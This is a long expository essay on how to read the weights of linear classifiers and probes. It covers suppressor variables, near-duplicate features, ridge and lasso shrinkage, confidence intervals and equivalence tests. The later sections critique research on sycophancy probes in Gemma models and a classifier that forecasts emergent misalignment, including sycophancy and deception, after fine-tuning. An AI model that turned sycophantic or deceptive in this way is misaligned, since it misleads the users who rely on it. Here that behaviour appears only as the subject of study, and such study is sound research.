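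Haufe, Wilming and colleagues are less willing to say that a model "uses" such a feature. In one of their examples the suppressor cancels out completely, so the model's output is statistically independent of it, much as the predicted risk above stays the same when blood pressure rises normally with age. The disagreement is about whether to imagine editing only the age field, which changes the prediction, or actual ageing, which also raises blood pressure and leaves the prediction unchanged.

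A hiring model may have a large coefficient on sex because sex carries information about the label, or because the model is removing sex differences from another feature, as the 2026 paper notes. An auditor cannot tell which from the coefficient alone. Attribution methods such as SHAP can also give weight to suppressors.

Age by itself is not associated with the disease, but it is among people with the same blood pressure, since a reading of 150 is more alarming at 30 than at 70. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes suppressors as features that depend on the label only when another feature is taken into account. That other feature is a collider, meaning that both the label and the suppressor affect it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and the bias that colliders cause as two aspects of the same phenomenon, and notes that definitions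 of "suppressor" since 1941 partly contradict one another. The coefficient on age correctly describes the association among people with equal blood pressure, but it would be a mistake to read it as an association in the whole population or as an effect of ageing on the disease.

### Turning a filter into a pattern

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter because the weights extract a signal from the features. They use "pattern" for how strongly, and in which direction, the signal appears in each feature. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, so it can be very different from the pattern.

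For a single output, the conversion is

pattern = (covariance matrix of the features) × (weights)

up to a constant factor. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the classifier's summed score. In the two-electrode example, the weights are 1 for A and 2 for B. Over all trials, the variance at A is 3.27, because the difference between the classes adds 1.5² to the noise. The pattern is therefore 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67 at A and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 at B. This correctly places the signal at A alone.

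For the company's risk model, the conversion gives message length a value of 0.6 × 0.78 − 0.47 = 0, which is again correct. The disease feature that had a coefficient of 0 gets a pattern value of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both values are the features' original correlations with the score. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues prove that this always holds for ordinary least squares, so the conversion adds nothing there to checking each feature against the label separately. With a penalty or a logistic loss, the two methods can give different results.

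The disease feature also shows a limit of the method, because it has a substantial pattern value even though the model ignores disease mentions entirely. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) objects that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. It illustrates this with models whose weights are fixed at zero in large areas of an image. Two classifiers that make the same predictions from different features will have the same pattern. A pattern therefore helps answer the data question but is a poor guide to what the classifier computes.

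A larger simulation suggests that the conversion works well for its intended purpose. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise the remaining 30%. They compared each set of weights with the true pattern.

| Logistic regression | Correlation of the weights with the true pattern |
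|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| Lasso | 0.65 |
| Ridge | 0.76 |

After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. Penalties made the raw weights more faithful, but all the classifiers still had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. The weights also varied much more from one dataset to the next than the patterns did.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues conclude that penalties cannot make such weights interpretable. Sparse weights do not imply that the signal is in few places, since a few channels may be enough to extract a signal present in many. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (2016) replies that penalties can help if researchers do not choose the penalty's strength by accuracy alone. In its simulation, the most accurate model was not sparse, although the true pattern was.

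Other remedies are more limited. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests several ways of removing correlations between features before training and finds that only partial regression removes the suppressor's influence from the best linear classifier. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) suggests interpreting only a model's accuracy, not its weights. This avoids misreading the weights but doesn't show which features matter.

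### How often suppressors get large weights

These examples prove that a suppressor can have a large weight, but they don't show how common this is. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) object that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues chose cases with weak signals. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda tested a wider range using real noise from electrodes implanted in an epilepsy patient resting with closed eyes. They kept 38 channels after discarding bad ones, divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions, A and B, and added an artificial signal to the A trials. The signal was 1 to 8 times the size of the noise and appeared on 2 to all 38 channels.

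One study trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked whether the channels with the largest weights contained the signal. False positives occurred mainly when the signal was weak and disappeared when it was strong. Channels without any signal rarely ranked in the top ten. Testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as the ground truth, also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

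The classifiers probably succeeded because a penalised classifier can separate strong signals without cancelling any noise, so it gains little from a suppressor. The result is reassuring for problems with strong signals, but the noise came from one patient, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlation between the channels' noise, which creates suppressors. They also admit that it is hard to know how strong the signal is in a real problem. Large weights are often a fairly good guide to where a signal is, but one cannot tell from a weight map when they are misleading.

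### Near-duplicate features

Suppressors can get misleading weights even when training finds the best possible coefficients. Near-duplicate features cause a separate problem by making the coefficients unstable. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this instability in two physics datasets in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*. One dataset has 21,263 superconducting materials, with 81 features for predicting the temperature below which each material loses its electrical resistance. Most of the features are averages and other summaries of properties such as atomic mass. The other dataset has 40,000 simulated particles in a glass-forming liquid, with 60 features for predicting how far each particle will move. These features are averages of six physical quantities over each of ten distances.

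Sharma and colleagues fitted a least-squares model to each of 500 random samples with ten examples per feature. The models predicted well, but their coefficients varied so much between samples that a coefficient's standard deviation was often at least as large as its average.

With 200 examples per feature, most of this variation disappeared. The models explained about 74% of the variance in test data in both cases (R² of 0.735 and 0.739), almost the same as in the training data, so they were not overfitting. Yet very similar features, such as the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass, still had coefficients with opposite signs. These two features correlate strongly with each other, and their correlations with the critical temperature have the same sign.

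Sharma and colleagues regard such signs as physically inconsistent, but the signs may still carry real information. The gap between a mean and a geometric mean grows as the values become more unequal, so a model that gives the two opposite signs could be measuring how much the atomic masses in a material differ. That would be a sensible use of the features, but a reader who looked at either coefficient alone would miss it.

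The standard measure of this instability is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features can predict. Under the usual assumptions, the variance of a coefficient from sample to sample is proportional to its VIF and inversely proportional to the number of examples. A common rule of thumb treats a VIF above 10 as severe, which means that the other features predict more than 90% of the variance.

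In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius has a VIF of around 10,000, so the other features predict about 99.99% of its variance. This overlap makes its coefficient about 100 times as uncertain, and offsetting that would take roughly 10,000 times as much data. The coefficient is still among the largest in the model, so ranking features by coefficient size would put near the top a feature that the others almost completely predict.

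A low VIF does not rule out suppression. Message length, with its coefficient of −0.47, has a VIF of only 1.6, and weight in the body-fat example has a VIF of about 4.1, both well below 10. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) uses regression to study how a probe's logit for the word "up" depends on the frequency and predictability of phrases such as "pick up". The paper reports low VIFs and interprets each coefficient as what one feature adds once the other is in the model. This interpretation is correct for coefficients fitted together, but low VIFs show only that the estimates are fairly stable, not that predictability would have the same sign if frequency were left out.

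### Why the signs alternate

Adding and subtracting the two-feature formulas shows where the opposite signs come from:

w₁ + w₂ = (r₁ + r₂) / (1 + r)

w₁ − w₂ = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − r)

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the label. The sum of their coefficients is 0.98 / 1.98, or about 0.49, and small errors in the correlations hardly change it. The difference is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, because dividing by 1 − r multiplies the gap between 0.50 and 0.48 by 50. The coefficients are therefore about 0.75 and −0.25. If the two correlations with the label were swapped, which could well happen by chance in a sample of 100 examples, the coefficients would swap too.

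Features swap places only if they are about equally useful as well as highly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which studies importance rankings rather than coefficients, found this in data on breast tumours. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of pairs of training runs, which is close to chance. Another two features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%.

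With more features, the same calculation uses the eigenvectors, or modes, of the correlation matrix. Each mode is a weighted combination of the features that is uncorrelated with the other modes, and its eigenvalue is its variance. For two features, the modes are their sum and their difference, with eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. Least squares divides each mode's association with the label by its eigenvalue, which greatly amplifies modes that barely vary. Among near-duplicates, those modes are differences between neighbouring features, which is why the signs alternate. The smallest eigenvalue in the superconductor data is about 0.00005, so least squares multiplies that mode's association by about 20,000.

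Predictions stay good because these modes hardly affect them. In the example with a correlation of 0.98, moving 0.3 of weight from one feature to the other would reduce the variance explained by only about 0.4 percentage points, while increasing both coefficients by 0.3 would reduce it by 36 points. The data therefore determine the pair's total weight quite precisely but barely constrain how it is split between the two features.

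### What a ridge penalty repairs

A ridge penalty of strength λ adds λ to each eigenvalue before the division. This makes little difference to a mode with an eigenvalue of 1.98 but a great deal to one with an eigenvalue of 0.02. These are the results in the same example:

| Penalty λ | w₁ | w₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 25.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.09 | 25.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 24.5% |

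Sharma and colleagues found much the same in their physics data. With a penalty of 0.1, the coefficients varied far less between samples, most of the alternation disappeared, and predictions remained good. In those two datasets and several others, including ones on wine quality and household energy use, a penalty of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 was enough to bring the largest VIF below 10.

The penalty does not establish which coefficients to interpret. In the table, it changes the second feature's coefficient from negative to positive but lowers the variance explained by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either sign. As the penalty grows, the coefficients become proportional to each feature's separate correlation with the label. A ridge coefficient therefore reflects both what a feature adds to the others and how it correlates with the label on its own, and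 a stronger penalty gives more weight to the correlation.

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues recommend using fewer features, for instance by removing those with very large VIFs. Removing one of two near-duplicates stabilises the other's coefficient. In the example, the remaining feature would have a coefficient of 0.50 or 0.48, depending on which one the analyst kept, and that coefficient would represent what the two features have in common.

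## Why small and zero coefficients are easy to misread

Sharma and colleagues recommend dropping near-duplicate features before training a classifier. Someone reading a finished classifier can't do that, and often has only a list of coefficients, many of them close to zero. They can misread a small coefficient in two opposite ways, either by concluding that the feature doesn't matter or by treating the coefficient as a real effect and looking for a reason why its sign makes sense.

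### How penalties make coefficients small

Suppose a feature raises the company's risk score by exactly 1 per unit and is uncorrelated with all the other features. Without a penalty and with plenty of data, least squares gives it a coefficient of 1. If the feature's variance is v and the penalty's strength is λ, ridge instead gives it v / (v + λ). Lasso gives it 1 − λ / (2v), or zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

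| Feature | Variance | Ridge coefficient | Lasso coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised feature | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Flag on half of messages | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Flag on 1% of messages | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0 |

All three features have the same effect per unit. The rare flag gets a tiny coefficient because it is absent from 99 messages in 100, so using it hardly lowers the average error, while the penalty on its coefficient is as large as it would be for a common feature. Neither the 0.09 nor the 0 means that the flag is weak evidence when it is present.

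A ridge penalty also spreads a coefficient across copies of the same feature. If the standardised feature appears ten times under different names, ten coefficients of 0.1 add 0.1λ to the penalty, while a single coefficient of 1 adds λ. Ridge therefore splits the weight evenly. With λ = 0.1, each copy gets 1 / (10 + 0.1) = 0.099. Each coefficient looks small, but together they total 0.99, slightly more than the 0.91 that a single copy would get.

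Lasso penalizes ten coefficients of 0.1 exactly as much as one coefficient of 1. If several features are identical copies, any split of the weight among them with the same total is equally good, and the training algorithm's internal order determines which split it returns. If the copies are only nearly identical, lasso usually keeps one and drops the others. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes this choice as fairly arbitrary and notes that small changes in the training data can reverse it. The elastic net, a mix of the lasso and ridge penalties like the one Wong and colleagues used, behaves more like ridge here and gives identical features equal coefficients, as *A Component Lasso* (2013) explains.

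A coefficient of 0.099 still accurately measures the effect of its own column, since changing one copy by one unit and leaving the other nine alone moves the output by 0.099. But in real inputs all ten copies always change together, which moves the output by 0.99 per unit, so someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses the information has to add up the coefficients.

### Zeros that change with the sample

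In *Machine Learning*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) tested how much the variables selected by lasso depend on the sample. They randomly divided 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey into ten groups of about 5,000. They then fitted a lasso model to each group, with 150 candidate variables for predicting the logarithm of a home's value. The penalty was the same for every model, so differences in tuning could not affect the result.

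Each model left more than half of the variables unused, but the unused variables differed from group to group, with few stable patterns. The models still predicted about equally well.

In an earlier model fitted to the same survey, the number of dining rooms had a coefficient of zero. Mullainathan and Spiess warn against concluding that dining rooms are unimportant, even given the other variables. Homes with more dining rooms also tend to have more bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, and a model can predict prices about equally well from different combinations of these. In ordinary regression, this ambiguity would appear as large standard errors. Lasso software typically prints a zero with no standard error, and calculating one is hard because it has to account for both the selection of variables and the estimation of their coefficients.

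Dropping a feature also changes the coefficients of those that remain. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a tutorial that uses the same housing data, follows the coefficient on bathrooms as the lasso penalty grows. The coefficient rises at first because lasso drops dining rooms and bedrooms, and bathrooms pick up part of their effect, which more data would not correct.

One remedy, called stability selection, is to refit the lasso on many random subsamples and keep only the features it selects consistently. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that this can fail when several highly correlated features are proxies for one important hidden variable. Lasso typically selects one of these proxies each time, but not always the same one. If it selects each of ten proxies equally often, each appears in about 10% of the subsamples, and a rule that requires 50% would reject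 all ten. The resulting model can predict worse than a single lasso fit. Faletto and Bien's alternative counts how often lasso selects any member of a group of correlated features.

A related problem can arise when a sparse autoencoder is trained, before anyone builds a classifier on it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from 96 random seeds and finds that some features, which it calls unstable, rarely reappear from one seed to another, although the low-dimensional spaces they span do. The coefficient of an unstable feature may therefore have no counterpart in a classifier built on another autoencoder, even if a group of features carries much the same information in both.

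### Many weak features

A classifier can also be accurate because it combines thousands of features, each almost useless alone. Suppose a probe reads 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3-8B's activations. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The two classes' averages differ by 0.1 on each coordinate.

Adding up n coordinates multiplies the difference between the classes by n but the standard deviation only by √n. For all 4,096, the difference is 409.6 and the standard deviation is 64, so the classes are 6.4 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. When the classes are d standard deviations apart, it equals Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

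| Coordinates added up | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 6.4 | Above 0.9999 |

The best possible classifier gives every coordinate the same coefficient of 0.1, so a list of its top features would be meaningless. Removing any 100 coordinates would reduce the separation only from 6.4 to 6.3. Wong and colleagues' dense sentiment classifier was somewhat similar, keeping almost all its accuracy without its five largest weights.

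This calculation depends heavily on the coordinates being independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, the separation would be about 1 standard deviation and the AUROC 0.76, because noise that the coordinates share does not average out. *Sample size and statistical power considerations in high-dimensionality data settings* reports simulations with ten informative biomarkers among 1,000 features. All four types of classifier had less statistical power when the ten were correlated than when they were independent. Other patterns of correlation can help a classifier, as suppressors do, so the combined effect of many small coefficients can only be found by testing them together.

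### Small weights in a sycophancy probe

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) drew a conclusion from small weights that this arithmetic does not support. They fine-tuned only a few neurons in each of two small Google language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to make the models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to defer to users who are wrong. To choose the neurons, they trained linear probes to distinguish sycophantic responses from others, one using the features of a sparse autoencoder and another using the raw activations.

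Most of the autoencoder probe's weights were near zero, but a few were very large. The raw probe's weights were all near zero. O'Brien and colleagues had stated that larger probe weights correspond to more important features, and they took this difference to show that "most raw residual features carry less signal".

Yet the paper reports that the raw probe reached 100% accuracy on data like its training data, compared with 93–100% for the autoencoder probe, and it treats the raw probe's accuracy as the upper limit. If those figures are right, the raw probe's small weights together carried at least as much usable signal as the other probe's spikes. Elsewhere the paper gives accuracies of about 60% for the raw probe and 80% for the autoencoder probe, without reconciling them with the figures above. If these other figures are right, the raw probe was weaker, but the evidence for that is its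 accuracy rather than the size of its weights.

A probe can be highly accurate even if all its weights are small. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates per layer. If the class means differed by 0.1 standard deviations on each coordinate and the coordinates were independent, the total separation would be 4.8 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the means would classify 99% of examples correctly.

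A single strong signal can produce small weights on every coordinate. Suppose the signal lies along a direction that has equal components in all 2,304 coordinates. A probe of length 1 along that direction has a weight of 1/48, or about 0.02, on each coordinate. Rotating the axes so that one points along the signal would give the same probe one weight of 1 and 2,303 weights of zero, without changing its outputs. The absence of large weights may therefore show only that the signal isn't aligned with the axes.

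This doesn't affect O'Brien and colleagues' other reason for preferring the autoencoder probe, which is that people can inspect its features. But their selection rule also shows how much a focus on large weights leaves out. They kept the neurons with the largest scores until these made up 20% of the total score, which took about 3% of the neurons and left 80% of the total in the other 97%.

They also fine-tuned neurons chosen with the raw probe, which should have worked clearly worse if that probe's weights carried little signal. They report that it worked better on several tests for the larger model and worse for the smaller one. They did not compare either method with fine-tuning randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of neurons mattered.

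### How uncertain a small coefficient is

The opposite mistake is to treat a small coefficient as a discovery. A coefficient of 0.05 describes one fixed classifier exactly, but it is an estimate when used as evidence about the data, because a different sample would have produced a different number.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The procedure that produces it gives intervals containing the true value in 95% of samples, and the interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. *Common Mistakes in Interpretation of Regression Coefficients* gives the example of a slope of 2.18 with an interval from 1.80 to 2.56, and recommends reporting the range. Leaving out the interval does limited harm for a slope that large, but the interval for a coefficient near zero often includes both positive and negative values.

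For a yes/no feature in an unpenalised logistic regression, the standard error is roughly

1 / √(n × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where n is the number of examples, p the share with a positive label and q the share with the feature. This assumes weak effects and uncorrelated features. If half of the messages need review and half carry the flag, the standard error is 4 / √n, or 0.13 with 1,000 messages. A coefficient of 0.05 then has an interval from about −0.20 to 0.30. If the true value were 0.05, about 35% of such samples would give a negative estimate. It would take about 25,000 messages to narrow the interval enough to exclude zero.

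Coefficients for rare features are much less certain. A flag on 1% of the 1,000 messages appears only ten times, and its coefficient has a standard error of 0.64. Even an estimate of 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, would be compatible with no effect.

A long list of coefficients can also include some that look meaningful by chance. If 100 features have no relationship with the label, about five will pass a test at the usual 5% level. Lasso does not reliably filter such features out. The housing tutorial added 20 columns of random numbers to 43 real variables and chose the penalty that gave the best predictions in cross-validation. Lasso kept 49 coefficients, so at least six belonged to random columns. Each of those six had a sign, and a reader could probably have invented an explanation for it.

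### "Not significant" and "negligible"

When a 95% interval includes zero, the coefficient is not statistically significant at the 5% level. People often take this to mean that the feature has no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls this a fundamental misinterpretation, because a real effect can also produce this result when the study has too few subjects or too much variability to detect it.

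To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to rule out effects large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends using two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, which sets a positive and a negative bound. One test checks whether effects at or above the positive bound can be rejected, and the other checks whether effects at or below the negative bound can be. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

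Suppose the company decides that a flag matters only if it can change the probability of needing review by more than 5 percentage points. Because a coefficient divided by four is an upper limit on that change, the bounds are −0.2 and +0.2. The same estimate of 0.05 then supports different conclusions depending on the amount of data. (The flag is again on half of the messages, and half need review.)

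| Messages | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.16 to 0.26 | No | No |
| 10,000 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 messages, the company has learned little about the flag. With 100,000, it has good evidence that the effect is real but too small to matter. A significance test alone would have treated the first two cases alike and might have made the third look the most important.

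*From Digital Engagement to Physical Activity*, a study of online fitness communities, reports that its main coefficient, for the link between online engagement and exercise, was not significant. The 90% interval ran from −0.046 to 0.077, which ruled out standardised effects of 0.10 or more in either direction, but not effects of 0.05. The study could not have ruled out effects of 0.05 even if the estimate had been exactly zero, because the interval is about 0.12 wide and would not fit between −0.05 and 0.05. The researchers chose these bounds after finding that the coefficient was not significant, so they present the analysis as exploratory.

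### Too many features for the data

Standard errors from ordinary software can be wrong when a classifier has many features. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated unpenalised logistic regressions with 4,000 examples and 800 features. This gave them five examples per feature, and the features were independent, so correlations between them could not distort the results.

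The estimated coefficients centred on about 1.5 times their true values. This is the opposite of shrinkage, and it makes predictions overconfident. An input with a true logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) would on average get a logit of 3 (95%). With ten examples per feature, the coefficients were still about 17% too large.

The estimates for irrelevant features averaged zero but varied far more than the standard theory predicts, with a standard deviation of 4.75 instead of 2.66. (These numbers are large because Sur and Candès gave the features a very small scale, and in standardised units they are about 0.075 and 0.042.) As a result, 10.8% of tests on an irrelevant feature gave a p-value of 5% or less, when only 5% should have. P-values of 0.01% or less were nearly 14 times as common as they should be, which is especially bad for anyone who screens hundreds of features and trusts only the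 most extreme results.

In that simulation, half of the features were irrelevant and half had true coefficients of around 7. A draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.75 exceeds 7 in absolute value about 14% of the time. Roughly 56 of the 400 irrelevant features would therefore get coefficients larger in magnitude than the typical true value, with random signs.

Sur and Candès show that the size of these errors depends only on the number of examples per feature and the overall strength of the signal. They estimate that strength by fitting smaller and smaller subsamples until the classes become perfectly separable, then use the estimate to correct the results. The correction also worked on simulated genetic data. But their theory assumes independent features and no penalty, so dividing the coefficients of a typical penalised probe by 1.5 would not reliably correct them.

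With even fewer examples per feature, unpenalised training has no solution. Once there are more than half as many features as examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly in large problems of this kind, even if the labels are random. Doubling all the coefficients then always makes the training labels more probable, so the coefficients grow until the software stops.

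When features outnumber training examples, the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined. With one training example whose two features both equal 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same logit as weights of 3 and −2. A probe with 2,304 coordinates and 1,200 training examples has at least 1,104 independent directions in which its weights could change without affecting any training logit. A ridge penalty sets the weights' components along those directions to zero. Gradient descent without a penalty leaves them at their initial values, which may be random. In both cases, those components depend on the training method and contain no information about the labels.

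Such weights can be similar across probes even if the data don't fully determine them. O'Brien and colleagues trained their probes on about 1,200 examples and found "remarkable consistency" when they combined different layers. One weight for layer 20, for instance, was 1.122, 1.132 and 1.114 in three probes. But if all three were trained on the same examples, chance patterns in that sample affected them all, and a consistent training method would tend to fill in the undetermined parts the same way each time. Retraining on new examples would be a better test.

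### What would justify "this feature hardly matters"

To claim that a feature hardly matters in the data, one needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every effect large enough to care about. The interval must be in meaningful units, such as percentage points of risk for a message that carries the flag. One also needs to check that no correlated feature is acting as a proxy for the feature.

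Even when a feature's coefficient has a narrow interval around zero, another feature may be standing in for it. In the earlier example, where mentions of a disease had a coefficient of 0 alongside mentions of a pathogen, enough data would produce a very narrow interval around zero. Yet the coefficient would rise to 0.4 if the company stopped recording pathogen mentions. The interval would justify only the claim that disease mentions add almost nothing once pathogen mentions are in the model.

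A penalty makes the problem harder to notice. Without one, near-duplicate features widen each other's confidence intervals. With a ridge penalty, refitting the ten-copy model on many samples could give coefficients that all stay close to 0.099. If the smallest effect of interest were 0.2, all ten features would appear negligible, although their combined effect is 0.99. Refitting shows how much the penalised coefficients vary between samples, but not how far the penalty has moved them. For correlated features, it is therefore better to estimate the effect of the whole group, or to remove the group and retrain the classifier to see how much accuracy drops.

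## A four-feature classifier read coefficient by coefficient

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports unusually full diagnostics for its small classifier, so readers can check an interpretation of the classifier's weights against other evidence.

The classifier predicts a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a small dataset. Fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the user, can also make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Each prediction covers one model, one dataset and one of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy or deception.

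To get the labels, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, each with one misaligned option. They asked each model every question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning. A failure mode "emerged" if the model chose misaligned options significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless data would cause in the same model. The training set has 2,336 cases from 12 weaker models and 20 datasets, and the failure mode emerged in about a quarter of them. The test set has 426 cases from five stronger models and nine other datasets.

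### The features and their weights

| Feature | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure mode emerged in the training cases | Failure mode |
| Coherence | How deliberately the data push a model toward this failure mode | Dataset and failure mode |
| Spillover | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode | Dataset |
| Prior rate | How often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning | Model and failure mode |

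Two language models produce the coherence score. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any bad behaviour in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report, some of the rows and a definition of the failure mode, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The feature is the average of five such scores. If a hypothetical dataset's highest coherence score were 80, for sycophancy, and it scored 60 for deception, its spillover would be 80 for both failure modes. Spillover is meant to capture how broadly a dataset corrupts a model, and it correlates 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerge.

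The deployed classifier is a logistic regression with a light ridge penalty. Chen and colleagues also fitted an unpenalised version to calculate p-values. All weights are per standard deviation.

| Feature | Deployed weight | Unpenalised weight | p-value | p-value with cases grouped by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | +0.96 | +0.97 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Coherence | −0.50 | −0.79 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
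| Spillover | +2.40 | +2.81 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Prior rate | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.003 | 0.086 |

The deployed intercept is −1.97, so a case with average values on all four features gets a forecast of 12%. Raising only one feature by a standard deviation changes the forecast to 27% if that feature is the base rate, 61% if it is spillover, 8% if it is coherence and 10% if it is the prior rate.

A reader with only the four weights would get this arithmetic right, and would correctly conclude that a dataset's contents strongly affect the forecast while the choice of model hardly does. But they would probably also conclude that the classifier depends most on spillover and that data aimed coherently at a failure mode make that failure less likely, both of which the other diagnostics contradict. They would probably also think that a model which already misbehaves is slightly safer to fine-tune,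 which the other diagnostics give little support.

### Why coherence has a negative weight

Spillover is the maximum of the coherence scores, and the two features have a correlation of 0.97. Each has a variance inflation factor of 16, so among cases that are alike in the other three features, spillover typically varies by only a quarter of its overall standard deviation. With the unpenalised weight of 2.81, an increase of a full standard deviation multiplies the odds by 16.7, but an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation only doubles them.

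Coherence and spillover nearly always rise together. If both rise by one standard deviation, the deployed version's logit rises by 2.40 − 0.50 = 1.90, and the forecast for an average case goes from 12% to 48%. In the unpenalised version, the logit rises by 2.02. The penalty changed the two weights by 0.41 and 0.29 but their sum by only 0.12, as usually happens with near-duplicate features.

Chen and colleagues call coherence a "textbook suppressor" and warn that the sign of its coefficient does not mean that coherent targeting lowers the risk. The warning is right, but the term doesn't quite fit, because coherence also predicts the label on its own. A classifier using only coherence reached a test AUROC of 0.717, slightly better than one using only spillover (0.688). Coherence is closer to the earlier example of disease mentions, which are associated with higher risk but got a negative coefficient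 when the classifier also included pathogen mentions.

To check that the results did not depend on coherence's negative weight, Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier without allowing negative weights on the content features. Coherence then got a weight of exactly zero, and the test AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.802.

The negative weight on coherence still affects individual forecasts. In the invented dataset, sycophancy and deception have the same spillover, but sycophancy has higher coherence. If their base rates and prior rates were equal, the deployed classifier would give sycophancy the lower risk, even though the data push most strongly toward sycophancy. Someone who used the forecasts to decide which failure mode to test first would be slightly misled.

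### How much each feature is worth

*Alignment Forecasting* says in its main text that the classifier "leans almost entirely" on spillover, but concludes in its appendix that the base rate dominates. Spillover appears to matter most judging by the weights, while the base rate appears to matter most when the classifier is retrained without each feature in turn.

| Feature removed | AUROC lost on training data | AUROC on test data |
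|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.797 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.655 |
| Spillover | 0.012 | 0.809 |
| Coherence | 0.002 or less | 0.802 |
| Prior rate | 0.002 or less | 0.782 |
| Spillover and coherence | Not reported | 0.736 |

The loss of 0.012 understates the value of spillover. When Chen and colleagues removed spillover, they kept coherence, which could supply nearly the same information. They report removing both features only for the test set, where the AUROC fell by 0.061. Reading the dataset is therefore clearly useful, even though the classifier can do without either feature by itself. The small gains from removing only one are probably noise, since the AUROC on the test set has a standard error of about 0.027.

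The test figures may also exaggerate the importance of the base rate. Without it, the other three features scored 0.655, but coherence alone scored 0.717. The weights learned for those three features evidently transferred poorly to new models and datasets. The four-feature classifier beat coherence alone by 0.080, compared with 0.142 over the three-feature classifier.

Which feature matters most also depends on what the forecast is for. A company worried about deception might want to choose the safest of several datasets. The base rate is the same for all of them, so it cannot rank them, and its AUROC within a single failure mode is exactly 0.5. The base rate and prior rate together reach 0.700, and all four features reach 0.792. If the company has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which failure modes to look for, the base rate alone reaches 0.824 and all four features reach only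 0.841. The content features raise AUROC by 0.092 in the first task and barely change it in the second, although their weights are the same in both.

Even without a near-duplicate, a large odds ratio would not guarantee good forecasts. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives the example of a yes/no genetic marker with an odds ratio of 10. If the marker is present in 80% of people with a disease, it is present in about 29% of people without it, and the marker's AUROC is 0.76.

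### Spillover and the theory behind it

The weight on spillover could also mislead readers about why emergent misalignment happens. Chen and colleagues included the feature because earlier researchers attributed the phenomenon to a broad misaligned persona that a model adopts, rather than to a match between the topics of the training data and the test questions. The weights of +2.40 for a broad push and −0.50 for a specific one appear to strongly support that theory.

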